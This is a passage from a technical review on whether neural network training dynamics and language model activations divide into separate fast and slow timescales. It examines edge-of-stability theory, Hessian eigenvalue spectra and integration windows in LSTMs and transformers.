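The slow part depends on x only through its variance, so the toy model meets condition 3, which requires the slow part to respond only to a summary of the fast part. If the push exceeded the slope of the riverbed, the weights would stop moving downstream.

Liu and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small by holding the learning rate at 0.0003, 0.0006 or 0.0012 for up to 5,000 steps and then bringing it to 0.0006 in every run. The three loss curves nearly coincided when compared at equal sums of learning rates, a rough measure of how far the weights could have travelled along the river. Smaller rates did slightly better, as expected if the valley narrows a little. In this language model, the amount of bouncing had little effect on progress along the river, at least early in training.

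### The edge of stability

The calculation so far assumes that ηa is small. For larger values, steeper directions do not always settle faster. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηa, so at ηa = 1 a single step reaches the riverbed. Above 1, the step overshoots and lands on the opposite hillside. At ηa = 1.9 it lands 90% as far from the riverbed as before, which gives a relaxation time of about 9.5 steps, and at 1.99 the relaxation time is about 100 steps. At ηa = 2 the distance from the riverbed stays the same, and beyond 2 it grows with each step.

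Neural networks often reach this point. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network, on a subset of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each step used all the training images, so there was no batch noise. The learning rate η was 0.01, so the threshold 2/η was 200. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rose during training and passed 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, the swings grew, and the loss went up. But then the sharpness dropped below 200, the swings shrank, and the cycle began again, while the loss kept falling over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

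The usual analysis of gradient descent cannot explain why the sharpness drops, because it treats the curvature as fixed. Suppose the weights have swung a distance x from the middle of the valley along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where L is the loss and S the sharpness, both at the middle of the valley. The term xSu changes sign at every step, so it averages out. The term ½x²∇S contains a square and does not. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term lowers the sharpness, and it does so more strongly when the swings are larger.

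Cohen and colleagues averaged over the swings to obtain an equation that they call the central flow,

dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½v∇S],

where w stands for the averaged weights and v is the average of x². When one direction is at the threshold and descending the loss would raise the sharpness further, they choose the v that cancels this rise and holds the sharpness at 2/η:

v = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

When the sharpness is below 2/η, v is zero and the equation describes ordinary gradient descent in continuous time. The averaged weights therefore move downhill but never enter a region where the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

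In tests on six network designs, the central flow generally stayed close to the actual weights and predicted the size of the swings. This is good evidence for condition 3, because the flow predicts where the weights go while keeping only the average square of the swings. When several directions are at the threshold, one average is not enough, and the flow must also include the correlations between swings along different directions.

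The central flow also shows progress that swings in the actual loss hide. The loss along the flow never rises, and the actual loss is higher by about v/η on average. At the edge of stability, this gap comes from swings that arise without noise along the directions at the threshold, whereas in the thermodynamic picture batch noise shakes the weights along directions well below it.

Condition 4, that the same variables stay on the same side of the division, is harder to meet. In the run described above, a second eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 3,600, and the weights began to swing along its direction too. Directions can also leave the threshold. A list of the swinging directions at one step therefore may not hold a thousand steps later, even though the same rule selects them throughout.

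The learning rate is part of that rule. In the simple river valley, halving the learning rate doubles every relaxation time but doesn't change the path the weights take. At the edge of stability, halving it also raises the threshold, so the weights can enter sharper regions and they take a different path. The choice of learning rate therefore affects the curvatures that researchers later measure.

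These results come from a narrow range of networks. The central flow takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could test it only on small networks and small datasets. It was less accurate at large learning rates and in networks with ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp corner. It was also less accurate with the cross-entropy loss, which language models use, than with squared error. Earlier studies found similar behaviour in training with batches, but the central flow does not yet cover that case.

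### Three timescales instead of two

Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow by informal reasoning. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) looks for conditions under which the flow follows from gradient descent. Berthier writes the loss as g + εh, where g forms a steep valley with a level floor and the much weaker term εh tilts the floor. As ε shrinks, training separates into three timescales.

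| Timescale | Steps if ε = 0.0001 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | The weights jump to the other side of the valley |
| ε^(−1/2) steps | 100 | The swings and the sharpness regulate each other in a cycle |
| ε^(−1) steps | 10,000 | The middle of the swings drifts along the valley |

The intermediate timescale belongs to the cycle of rising and falling sharpness. In Berthier's simplest example it obeys

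dA/ds = ηAb,  db/ds = η(1 − A²/2),

where A is the size of the swings, b is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η (both in units of √ε), and s is the number of steps multiplied by √ε. The swings grow while b is positive. Once A exceeds √2, they push the sharpness down, b becomes negative, and the swings shrink until the sharpness can rise again. The pair goes round in a closed loop, much as populations of predators and prey do.

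The step counts in the table are only orders of magnitude. With a learning rate of 0.3 and Berthier's usual settings for the example, the equations give about 1,500 steps for one small loop at ε = 0.0001. Berthier's damping formula predicts that the loops fade over about 16,000 steps. The ratio of these times is close to 10, although the table suggests 100.

Condition 2 requires the fast part to settle while the slow part stays still. The loops fade on the same timescale as the drift along the valley, so the swings do not reach a constant size before the middle of the valley has moved. But the drift depends only on the average of A² over a loop, and that average is steady, which is enough to meet the weaker form of the condition.

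When two or more directions are at the threshold, the swings generally have no constant pattern to settle into, and the fluctuations persist. When Berthier trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on part of CIFAR-10, the fluctuations of the sharpness shrank while one eigenvalue was at the threshold, then stayed large after a second had joined it.

Berthier derives the results using the method of multiple scales, which expands the motion in powers of √ε and rules out terms that would grow without limit. The derivation neither proves that the expansion converges nor bounds the error, so Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

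The derivation also assumes that, to leading order, the weights stay where the sharpness is at most 2/η, but Berthier gives an example in which they do not. In the simplest example, a slight sideways slope keeps the weights a little off the middle of the valley. Without this slope, x shrinks to almost zero before the sharpness reaches 2/η. The swings then take so long to grow that the sharpness climbs far past 2/η, and the eventual correction is so strong that training diverges. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some sideways disturbance, which noise or rounding errors could supply. In another version of the example, with a more symmetrical valley, the loops grow instead of fading, until the expansion no longer applies.

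The valley floor must also be tilted for the edge of stability to last. Berthier compares the analysis with July 2026 work by Lachlan MacDonald and René Vidal on large steps near a valley with a level floor. There, gradient descent moves towards flatter parts of the valley and nothing drives the sharpness back up, so the edge of stability is a passing phase. A lasting edge requires both the slow drift, which keeps raising the sharpness, and the swings, which keep lowering it.

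Berthier cites several observations as evidence that real networks resemble a steep valley with a small ε. For example, gradients lie mostly along the few sharpest directions, yet movement along these directions contributes nothing to the fall in the loss. These observations support the general shape of the valley but do not give a value of ε for any network.

### Where to cut between three timescales

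There are two ways to split these three timescales into fast and slow. Several rival models average over the jumps from side to side and keep the cycle of swings and sharpness. The central flow averages over that cycle as well, which leaves only the drift.

*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) gives separate equations for the point the weights swing around, the direction of the swings and their size. The size x follows dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x, where S is the sharpness, η is the learning rate and one training step lasts a time η. The swings take time to grow after the sharpness passes the threshold of 2/η, so the sharpness overshoots and then oscillates, as it does in actual training. The central flow has no overshoot because it holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η.

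Marion's model also suggests that the first spike in the loss is partly an effect of step size. When the swings become large, the path of the weights turns abruptly. When Marion simulated the model for a small network with eight short steps in place of each training step, the spike disappeared but the sharpness still stabilised. Starting with larger swings also reduced the spike, because the correction began sooner.

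Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, connect the two divisions. Their model, rod flow, treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and follows the rod's midpoint, direction and length. They show that averaging rod flow over the intermediate timescale gives the central flow.

Regis and Chewi checked this on a network with 156,710 weights, trained on 5,000 images, at a stage when two eigenvalues were at the threshold. At any moment the rod points in one direction, but over time it turns back and forth between the two sharp directions. They averaged its swings over longer and longer windows and compared the result with the summary in the central flow. On a scale where 0 means the two are identical, the difference fell from 0.69 for a window of one step to 0.06 for 250 steps.

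This puts the intermediate timescale at a few hundred steps in one small network. Calculating a separation ratio would also require the timescale of the slow drift, which the comparison does not measure. Regis and Chewi do note that the midpoint barely moves during the window, as expected if there is a gap.

Both kinds of model predict training well. In tests of plain gradient descent on three small networks, rod flow was three to four times closer to the actual weights than the next-best model on two networks, and the central flow was slightly better on the third. Their errors grew with the number of sharp directions, about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and about twofold when a third did. The cycle is needed to explain spikes in the loss but can be averaged out when only the long-run path matters. The dynamics support both ways of separating fast from slow, so a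 timescale gap alone does not determine a single boundary between them.

Regis and Chewi also extended both flows to Adam, which brings the work closer to language model training. With a common momentum setting of 0.9, the threshold is 38/η, and it applies to a version of the sharpness that accounts for how Adam scales each weight's step. On the same three network designs, the flows followed training about 6 to 30 times more closely than a model without the swings. However, these tests used all the training images at every step, while language models train on batches.

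### Features that a network learns and then loses

In a two-layer network, the split may run between the layers. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, an earlier paper by Berthier, Andrea Montanari and Kangjie Zhou, analyzes wide networks that learn a target depending on a single direction in the data, and models training as a singularly perturbed system. In this account, which combines proofs with approximations and simulations, the network learns simple components of the target before complicated ones, with long plateaus in between. These learning times describe successive phases, not fast and slow parts that run at the same time.

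Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, describe two parts that do run at the same time. The data again have one direction that matters. A number R measures how well the first-layer weights line up with it, from 0 for no alignment to 1 for perfect alignment, and a second number a gives the size of the second-layer weights. Imai and colleagues let the dimension of the data, the batch size and then the number of neurons grow without limit, and they start all second-layer weights at the same value. Two equations then describe the whole network:

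dR/dτ = ½a(1 − R²)[2P′(R) − aQ′(R)],  da/dτ = P(R) − aQ(R).

The functions P and Q depend on the target and the network's activation function, and both are zero at R = 0. Training starts at R = 0, so at first a stays constant while R changes.

For example, if the activation function is z + (z² − 1) and the target is z − ¼(z² − 1), where z is the input along the relevant direction, then P = R − R²/2 and Q = R² + 2R⁴. In the solution that starts from a = 1, R rises to about 0.36 by time 1.5, and by then the system has reached its critical manifold. But a continues to grow slowly, which lowers the resting value of R, so R falls back to 0.1 at around time 470.

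The first layer has then lost most of the alignment it had gained. Researchers call this feature unlearning. Montanari and Pierfrancesco Urbani found it in an idealised, continuous-time form of training, and Imai and colleagues extended the analysis to training in steps with random batches. For other targets, the drift along the manifold runs the opposite way and the alignment keeps improving. According to Imai and colleagues, a strong nonlinear component in the target promotes unlearning, and a large starting value of *a* counteracts it.

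Imai and colleagues derive the separation of timescales from the equations instead of imposing it. At each moment, the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the two equations, has two eigenvalues that give the local speeds. They average the size of each eigenvalue over the run and define ε as the ratio of the slow average to the fast one. They assume that ε is small and that the fast direction lies close to R. Simulations support the assumption, and they prove that the speeds separate when R is small.

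In the worked case, the gap widens as unlearning proceeds. The fast eigenvalue is only about 6 times the size of the slow one at the start, but about 260 times its size when a has doubled. Changes this large can be lost in an average. R also returns to its resting value after a small disturbance at every positive value of a, so this case meets conditions 2 and 4 better than the edge of stability does.

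Conditions 1 and 3 are less informative here because the model has been reduced to two variables. Any two different relaxation times have a gap between them, and since R stands for the entire first layer, no details remain that could improve a prediction of a. The reduction depends on every neuron starting with the same second-layer weight. With different starting weights, each neuron could add its own relaxation times, which might fill the gap.

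## Do the measured speeds fall into groups or form a continuum?

The Hessian of GPT-2 small has about 124 million eigenvalues, one for each weight. Near a minimum, a direction with eigenvalue λ relaxes in about 1/(ηλ) steps. The full set of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, therefore determines the relaxation times, and a separation ratio is a ratio of eigenvalues. Condition 1 holds if the spectrum has an empty range that is wide compared with the spacing on either side of it.

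For language models trained with Adam, the relaxation times come from the eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian, which is the Hessian with each row divided by the typical size of the corresponding weight's gradient. Any such rescaling changes the eigenvalues, as does any other change of parametrization.

### Outliers and a bulk, or a straight line

Early measurements seemed to show a gap. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the older picture as a few large eigenvalues, called the outliers, and many close to zero, called the bulk. Image classifiers have roughly as many outliers as classes, according to the review of earlier work in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026).

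Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Depth, Not Data* that such a gap can exist in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row with nothing nonlinear in between. They balanced the data so that no input direction mattered more than another, and the nonzero eigenvalues still formed two clusters. With L layers and uniform starting weights, the upper eigenvalue is L times the lower one. If the network has ten inputs and ten outputs and must learn five directions, 25 eigenvalues belong to the upper cluster and 50 to the lower. The rest are zero, so a displacement along the corresponding directions never fades. The proof requires the spread within each cluster to be smaller than the factor L between them, much as condition 1 does. Their simulations, with 2 to 7 layers, gave separation ratios of about 2 to 7.

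Trained nonlinear networks look different. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, plotted the 6,000 largest eigenvalues of LeNet, a small image-recognition network, against their rank, with both axes logarithmic. After training, the points lay close to a straight line, apart from about ten outliers that strayed slightly from it. A straight line on such a plot means a power law,

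λ_k = λ_1 × k^(−s),

where k is the rank and s the exponent. On four image datasets, s was between 1.01 and 1.10. A statistical test on roughly the 1,000 largest eigenvalues rejected the power law for untrained networks but not for trained ones. Passing this test shows only that the data are consistent with a power law. Tang and colleagues later reported the same pattern in language models.

The same spectrum can look grouped on a linear scale and continuous on a logarithmic one. Suppose a million eigenvalues fall with rank k as k^(−1.3). Only 34 of them exceed 1% of the largest, so a histogram with 100 equally wide bars would put the other 999,966 in the first bar. The histogram would show a few outliers beside a bulk near zero, although the spectrum has no break beyond the first few ranks. Relaxation times are compared by ratio, so a logarithmic plot is better for identifying gaps.

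### Where could one cut a power law?

Under this power law, neighbouring eigenvalues differ by a factor of (1 + 1/k)^1.3. With a largest eigenvalue of 100 and a learning rate of 0.001, the relaxation times are as follows.

| Rank k | Relaxation time in steps | Time for rank k + 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 200 | 226 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 3,981 | 4,033 | 1.013 |
| 1,000 | 79,433 | 79,536 | 1.0013 |

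One could argue for a cut after the first or second direction, but further down, a cut at rank 100 is no better justified than one at rank 101 or 200. The slowest of a million directions takes 63 million times as long to settle as the fastest, but as in the row of a hundred cubicles, a large ratio between the extremes doesn't imply a gap between neighbors.

The exponent of 1.3 is only an illustration. Cao (2026), in *Emergent Low-Dimensional Topological Dynamics Dictate Generalization and Escape Mechanics*, reports exponents of 1.3 to 1.5 for ResNet-50, a larger image-recognition network, at three points in training. However, Cao does not state how many eigenvalues the fit covers, over what range, or how well the line fits, and the slope of 1.3 belongs to a reference line on the plot. This is too little information to rely on the reported exponents, especially as one of Cao's proofs needs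 an exponent above 1. The argument against a cut holds for any exponent s, because neighbouring eigenvalues at a high rank k differ by a factor of about 1 + s/k. A smaller exponent puts them even closer together.

Close spacing also makes individual directions hard to follow. Xie and colleagues apply a theorem that limits how far a small change in the Hessian can rotate an eigenvector. The limit is looser when neighbouring eigenvalues are closer together. With s near 1, it is about 10,000 times looser at rank 1,000 than at rank 10. Directions far down the list may therefore mix with their neighbours as training continues. This makes condition 4, that the same variables stay on the same side of the division, hard to check even if the eigenvalues hardly change.

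### How to estimate billions of eigenvalues

The Hessian of GPT-2 small would have about 15 million billion entries, far too many to store. But a program can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the matrix. One way is to compute the gradient at two nearby points that differ only along that vector, subtract one gradient from the other, and divide by the distance between the points.

The Lanczos method starts by multiplying a random vector by the Hessian. It then keeps the part of the result that is perpendicular to the earlier vectors, and repeats the process with that part. After m iterations, the numbers collected along the way form an m × m matrix whose eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate the spectrum. Each Ritz value has a weight, roughly the fraction of all the Hessian's eigenvalues that it represents. Ten iterations thus summarise the whole spectrum in ten weighted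 values.

Because of rounding errors, the vectors gradually stop being perpendicular, and the method then finds extra copies of the same eigenvalue, called ghosts. Making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones prevents ghosts, but the program must then keep all those vectors in memory.

Meterez and colleagues give the rule of thumb that m iterations can resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. With ten iterations, the limit is about a hundredth of the largest.

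### Ten values for 70 billion directions

Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, applied the method to a language model with 70 billion weights, a version of Meta's Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further. Ten iterations on a quarter of the WikiText dataset gave these Ritz values:

−82,222; −81,375; −50,411; −36,873; −22,339; −7,015; 0.0145; 4,249; 11,932; 21,408.

The value 0.0145 has almost all the weight. The other nine together represent only about 50 of the 70 billion directions.

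A spectrum with no gap could produce the ratio of about 290,000 between the smallest large positive value, 4,249, and the value near zero, 0.0145. By the rule of thumb, ten iterations cannot resolve eigenvalues smaller than about 800, and 0.0145 represents nearly everything below that. For example, a power law that starts at 21,408 with an exponent of 1 falls to 0.0145 by rank 1.5 million, which leaves more than 99.99% of the directions below that value. On news text, the value near zero was 0.0000011, so the ratio grew to more than a billion. Granziol expects a different random starting vector to change this value too, and concedes that the method cannot distinguish flat directions from nearly flat ones.

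Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extended the measurement to OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. They again used ten iterations, made no correction for ghosts, and measured the loss on stretches of 64 tokens. They describe the plot as only indicative because they do not know the details of the model's training.

In their tests on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, outliers appeared or disappeared depending on the distance between the two gradient evaluations. They were clear at distances between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Rounding errors are magnified when the distance is too short, while a distance that is too long averages the curvature over a stretch of the landscape. The measurement on the 120-billion-weight model used 0.0001, the lower end of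 the range that worked on Pythia-160M, which is 750 times smaller. We can't tell from either large measurement whether there is a gap.

### Directions that do not settle

Six of the ten WikiText eigenvalues are negative, and the 120-billion-weight model also had extremely large negative eigenvalues. The loss curves downwards along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, so each step of gradient descent multiplies a displacement in that direction by 1 + η|λ|. The weights therefore move away on a timescale of 1/(η|λ|) instead of relaxing to an equilibrium. If these directions belong to the fast part, condition 2 fails, because the fast part does not settle when the slow part is held fixed.

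Large negative eigenvalues are surprising in a finished model, since moving along those directions should lower the loss steeply. They may appear because researchers measure the Hessian on text that differs from the training data. Granziol tested this on Pythia-12B, whose training data are public. The negative eigenvalues disappeared as the sample of training data grew. On a separate set of Wikipedia text, the eigenvalues shrank with a larger sample, but large negative ones remained.

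Different text cannot be the whole explanation, because Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in a 168-million-weight language model they had trained themselves on 3 billion tokens of web text. At a batch size of 64 sequences, the most negative eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian were as large in magnitude as the most positive ones, and at 1,024 they were much larger. Their directions lay almost entirely in one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is neurons that are almost never active. Adam's average of squared gradients is close to zero for such a neuron's weights, and dividing by it inflates the curvature. If they are right, the optimizer's scaling produces part of the effect.

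Researchers can avoid negative eigenvalues by using the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights. Every direction then either relaxes or stays where it is, but the matrix describes a simplified loss. Meterez and colleagues tested this simplification by continuing training from saved checkpoints on a quadratic loss with this fixed curvature. With a batch size of 64, starting from the checkpoint at 90% of the run, the simplified loss predicted the real improvement to within 10% for most of the remaining steps. From checkpoints in the first half, it stayed that accurate for at most 0.3% of the run, or about 140 steps. A calculated relaxation time of several thousand steps is therefore not a reliable prediction early in training, because the quadratic loss becomes inaccurate long before the direction could settle.

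### A finer measurement of a smaller model

Meterez and colleagues also measured the spectrum of this model with 1,200 Lanczos iterations. They stored every vector, about 750 gigabytes for one checkpoint, and could resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. They checked the method on artificial spectra with known eigenvalues.

At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum split into a head and a tail near rank 8,192, the size of the model's vocabulary. The head directions lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. At a batch size of 1,024, this pattern disappeared. Meterez and colleagues attribute the difference to Adam, whose scaling cancels the layer's extra curvature at large batch sizes but only partly at small ones.

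This split is the best candidate for a gap in a language model, but the two parts of the curve may have no empty range between them. Meterez and colleagues say both parts resemble power laws. To meet condition 1, the eigenvalues would have to drop sharply within a few ranks, since a smooth power law with an exponent near 1 already falls almost fourfold between ranks 4,000 and 16,000. Even a sharp drop would depend on the batch size and probably on the vocabulary. A head of about 8,000 directions also doesn't match Liu and colleagues' estimate of 5 million fast directions in GPT-2 small, or the river-valley theorems, in which all directions but one are fast.

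The tail gives stronger evidence for a continuum. Its exponent was about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. The tail had nearly the same shape from about rank 100,000 to rank 10 million at every batch size, with or without Adam's scaling, especially for the Gauss-Newton matrix. The directions in the tail were spread over the layers roughly in proportion to each layer's number of weights, so there is no obvious place in the network to divide the tail into groups.

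*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) calculates that this measurement resolves about the first 3 million eigenvalues, and that roughly 98% lie below its limit. A gap could be hidden among them, but it would have little effect on the training run because it would separate directions that barely move from others that move even less. If the sharpest direction was at Adam's stability threshold of 38/η, a direction at the limit of resolution would need about 38,000 steps to settle, and most of the unresolved directions would need longer. At a batch size of 64, the whole run lasted about 46,000 steps.

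### A boundary that moves during training

Some theories of learning-rate schedules now start from a continuous range of speeds. Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, analyse a simple model that learns a linear function of fixed random features. The squared error along a direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks roughly as e^(−2λT), where T is the sum of the learning rates used so far. Each direction's error shrinks exponentially, but the total over many directions can fall much more slowly, as a power of T.

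Directions with λ well above 1/T have settled, while those with λ well below 1/T have hardly moved. The boundary therefore moves to smaller λ as training continues. In the k^(−1.3) example, it lies at rank 34 after 1,000 steps, 203 after 10,000 and 1,194 after 100,000. If the spectrum had a real gap, the number of settled directions would stop growing while the boundary crossed it.

The spectrum also determines how long the noise from one batch persists. The noise decays quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones, so its combined effect can also fade as a power of T. A schedule should therefore use a larger batch or a lower learning rate when the noise is strong and likely to last until the end of training.

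Wang and colleagues tested the theory on a language model with 300 million weights. They fitted a formula to its loss under one schedule, and the formula predicted the loss under another without refitting. On three text datasets, the exponents for how noise fades were 1.02, 0.95 and 1.00. In their theory, an exponent of 1 corresponds to eigenvalues that fall as 1/k, which is close to the exponent of 0.96 that Meterez and colleagues measured directly.

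This agreement is stronger evidence for the exponent than against gaps, because the fitted formula already assumes a power law. Wang and colleagues also prove that the error can follow a power law even if individual eigenvalues do not, as long as the combined contribution of all the eigenvalues below each cutoff follows one. A spectrum with small gaps can meet this condition, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence of a smooth spectrum.

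## Do a trained network's activations have separate timescales?

As a trained model processes text, some of its activations carry information from much earlier text, while others depend almost entirely on the current word. Researchers can measure how long an activation retains information by changing the earlier text and counting the tokens until the change no longer affects it. This count is the activation's relaxation time. Condition 1 requires the relaxation times to fall into a short group and a long group, with none in between.

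### Swapping the earlier text

In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) adapted a method from brain research to study an LSTM (long short-term memory) language model. This is a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and keeps what it has read in a fixed number of units. They mapped a layer of 650 units in a model that other researchers had already trained on Wikipedia.

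The researchers took 77 long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina* and split each one at a comma followed by "and". The model read the second half after the real first half, and again after each of 30 unrelated passages from the novel. Since the second half never changed, any difference in a unit's activation had to come from the earlier words. For each unit, they averaged the size of this difference at each word and fitted a falling curve to the averages. The unit's timescale was the number of words the difference took to drop by half, rounded up.

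About 70% of the 635 units with a usable curve had timescales under 3 words, and about 13% had timescales over 7 words. Some of the slowest units still differed strongly after 20 words. A second LSTM, which reads single characters, had a similar pattern. Fewer than 15% of its units had timescales over 10 characters, and the slowest took 50 characters.

These figures put about 17% of the word model's units between 3 and 7 words, a range that would have to be empty if the fast majority and slow minority were separate groups. One unit that earlier research had linked to sentence structure had a timescale of about 7 words and ranked 64th. Two units that track singular and plural nouns had timescales of about 3 words and ranked around 129th, so about 65 units lie between them and the sentence-structure unit.

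The slow units also differed in role. Each LSTM unit has gates that control how much old content it keeps and how much new input it takes in, and other units influence these gates. Slower units tended to have more strong connections to the gates, although the correlation was only 0.31. Chien and colleagues identified nine densely interconnected units, many of them slow or fairly slow, which they called controllers. Ten others, which they called integrators, had the longest timescales and more typical connections.

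Switching off the controllers made the model's predictions worse overall than switching off nine random units. Switching off the integrators did less damage overall than switching off random units, but slightly more at the last word of a sentence, where more context has built up. This division into roles may not be general, because a smaller LSTM and a GRU, a related design, also had few slow units, but in neither did slower units have more strong connections.

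The timescales were fairly reproducible. Timescales measured on Wikipedia sentences correlated with those from the novel at r = 0.82, and moving the split to the fifteenth token gave r = 0.83. But when a full stop separated the two passages, most timescales fell to nearly zero. The units apparently lose most of their old context when a sentence ends, so a timescale of 7 words applies only within a sentence.

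### Reading timescales from the gates

Researchers can also calculate an LSTM's timescales from its forget gates, without changing the text. At each word, a forget gate multiplies a unit's stored content by a number f between 0 and 1. If f stays constant and nothing new arrives, the content fades exponentially with a relaxation time of −1/ln f words, the same formula as for eigenvalues. The relaxation time is about 9.5 words when f is 0.9 and about 100 words when f is 0.99.

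Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, used this formula to predict how a network's timescales should be distributed. Earlier work had found that the statistical dependence between words falls as a power of the distance between them. A single unit forgets exponentially, which over long distances is much faster than any power law. Many units together can do better. If their timescales follow an inverse gamma distribution with shape parameter d, the average fraction left after t words is

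(1 + t)^(−d),

which is close to t^(−d) when t is large. The inverse gamma distribution has one peak and a long tail of slow units, with no empty range.

Mahto and colleagues then trained an LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and found that an inverse gamma distribution with d = 1.4 fitted its timescales. As a control, they trained an LSTM on generated text in which each word depended only on the one before. A narrow peak at half a word fitted that network's timescales better, so the spread came from the language and not from the network's design. However, they compared only these two shapes, and neither has two separate groups of timescales.

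The model predicted text slightly better, especially rare words, when its second layer's timescales were fixed in advance, with 80% below 20 words and the rest ranging into the thousands.

As with smooth loss curves, a network's overall forgetting can closely follow a power law even if the underlying timescales have wide gaps. For example, units with timescales of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 words can add up to nearly a power law if they are mixed in suitable proportions. The distribution of timescales across units is therefore better evidence of whether gaps exist than the overall rate of forgetting.

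### Integration windows in transformers

GPT-2 small has no forget gates, but researchers can still disturb its input. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, gave it passages of 600 words and replaced one word at a time with a plausible alternative. They recorded how much each unit changed at that word and at later ones, then averaged over many replacements. The resulting curve, which gives the influence of a word at each distance Δ, is the unit's integration window. Across all layers, the best fit was

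c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c) e^(−bΔ),

a mixture of a power law and an exponential.

Later layers had longer windows. The typical exponential part had a relaxation time of 0.23 words in layer 2 and 1.4 words in layer 6. The share c of the power law rose from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11, and its exponent a fell from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12. With a = 0.51, the power-law part shrinks by a factor of *e* over the first 6 words, again over the next 43, and again over about the next 300. An exponential would take equally long each time, so this part of the window has no single relaxation time.

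The exponential and power-law parts describe the same units, so treating the first as fast and the second as slow would not separate the units into two groups. The power law also covers every distance from one word upwards, so there is no gap between the two timescales. An untrained GPT-2 had a flat window apart from a spike at the replaced word, so the decline with distance is learned.

Sentence boundaries shorten the windows too. In later layers of GPT-2, a word's influence dropped at the end of its sentence, even though Skrill and Norman-Haignere had removed all punctuation and capital letters. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, measured predictions instead of activations. They compared GPT-2's and Qwen2.5's predictions from the last 1 to 20 words with their predictions from 100 words. The difference shrank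 as a power law of the shorter text's length and dropped sharply once that text covered the whole current sentence. But this drop nearly disappeared when they removed the punctuation mark before the sentence. A boundary may change the activations while hardly affecting the prediction of the next word, which would explain the disagreement.

The longer windows of later layers are weak evidence for longer relaxation times, because they need not come from slower components. Sarkar and Howard (2026), in *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, built a network with the same range of time constants in every layer. They trained it on an artificial language in which three letters form a word, three words form a sentence, and so on, up to sequences of 81 letters. They then scrambled the input in blocks of various sizes and measured how large the blocks had to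 be for a layer's response to stay half intact. The required size was about 1.2 letters in the first layer and 113 in the fourth. Each layer works on what the layer below has already combined, so its window can be longer without slower components.

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical 5/3 Spectral Scaling in Contextual Representations of Language*, looked for a preferred timescale without disturbing the text. They recorded how the final-layer activations of several transformers changed from one token to the next, and separated the changes into slow and fast fluctuations. A preferred timescale would appear as a bump or bend in the spectrum. For periods of about 10 to 100 tokens, the spectrum was a straight line on logarithmic axes, with an exponent close to 5/3. The line was nearly the same in four languages, and randomly reordering the activations destroyed it. This is evidence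 against a preferred timescale in that range, but the range covers only a factor of ten, and several broad groups of timescales could also blend into a straight line.

### A cached token does not decay

All these curves describe a word's average influence, which can fall with distance even when nothing stored in the model fades. In an attention layer, each new token produces a query, which the layer compares with the stored key of every earlier token. The better the match, the more of that token's stored value the layer uses. Each key and value stays the same while its token remains in the context window.

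A transformer may not have a relaxation time, because a relaxation time assumes that a disturbance shrinks and does not come back. In attention, a token's weight is proportional to *e* raised to its matching score. Suppose there are 1,001 earlier tokens. If one scores 10 and the others score 0, it gets 96% of the weight, whether it is the latest token or the earliest. If it also scores 0, it gets 0.1%. A change to an early token can therefore have almost no effect for hundreds of tokens and then a large effect when a matching query arrives.

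Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, tested how much the query matters. They took documents that contained the answers to trivia questions and replaced each answer with random words. Given the same documents, a transformer with 340 million weights produced the replacement in 16% of cases when prompted with the original question, and in 74% when prompted with the four words that came before the answer in the document.

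Reasoning after reading can also change how a model weighs the earlier text. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven language models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They used regression to estimate how strongly the letter at each position influenced the final preference. These estimates form an integration kernel, which must be flat for the count to be correct. The last letters had the most influence and the middle ones very little when the models answered directly, but the kernel was nearly flat when they wrote out their reasoning first.

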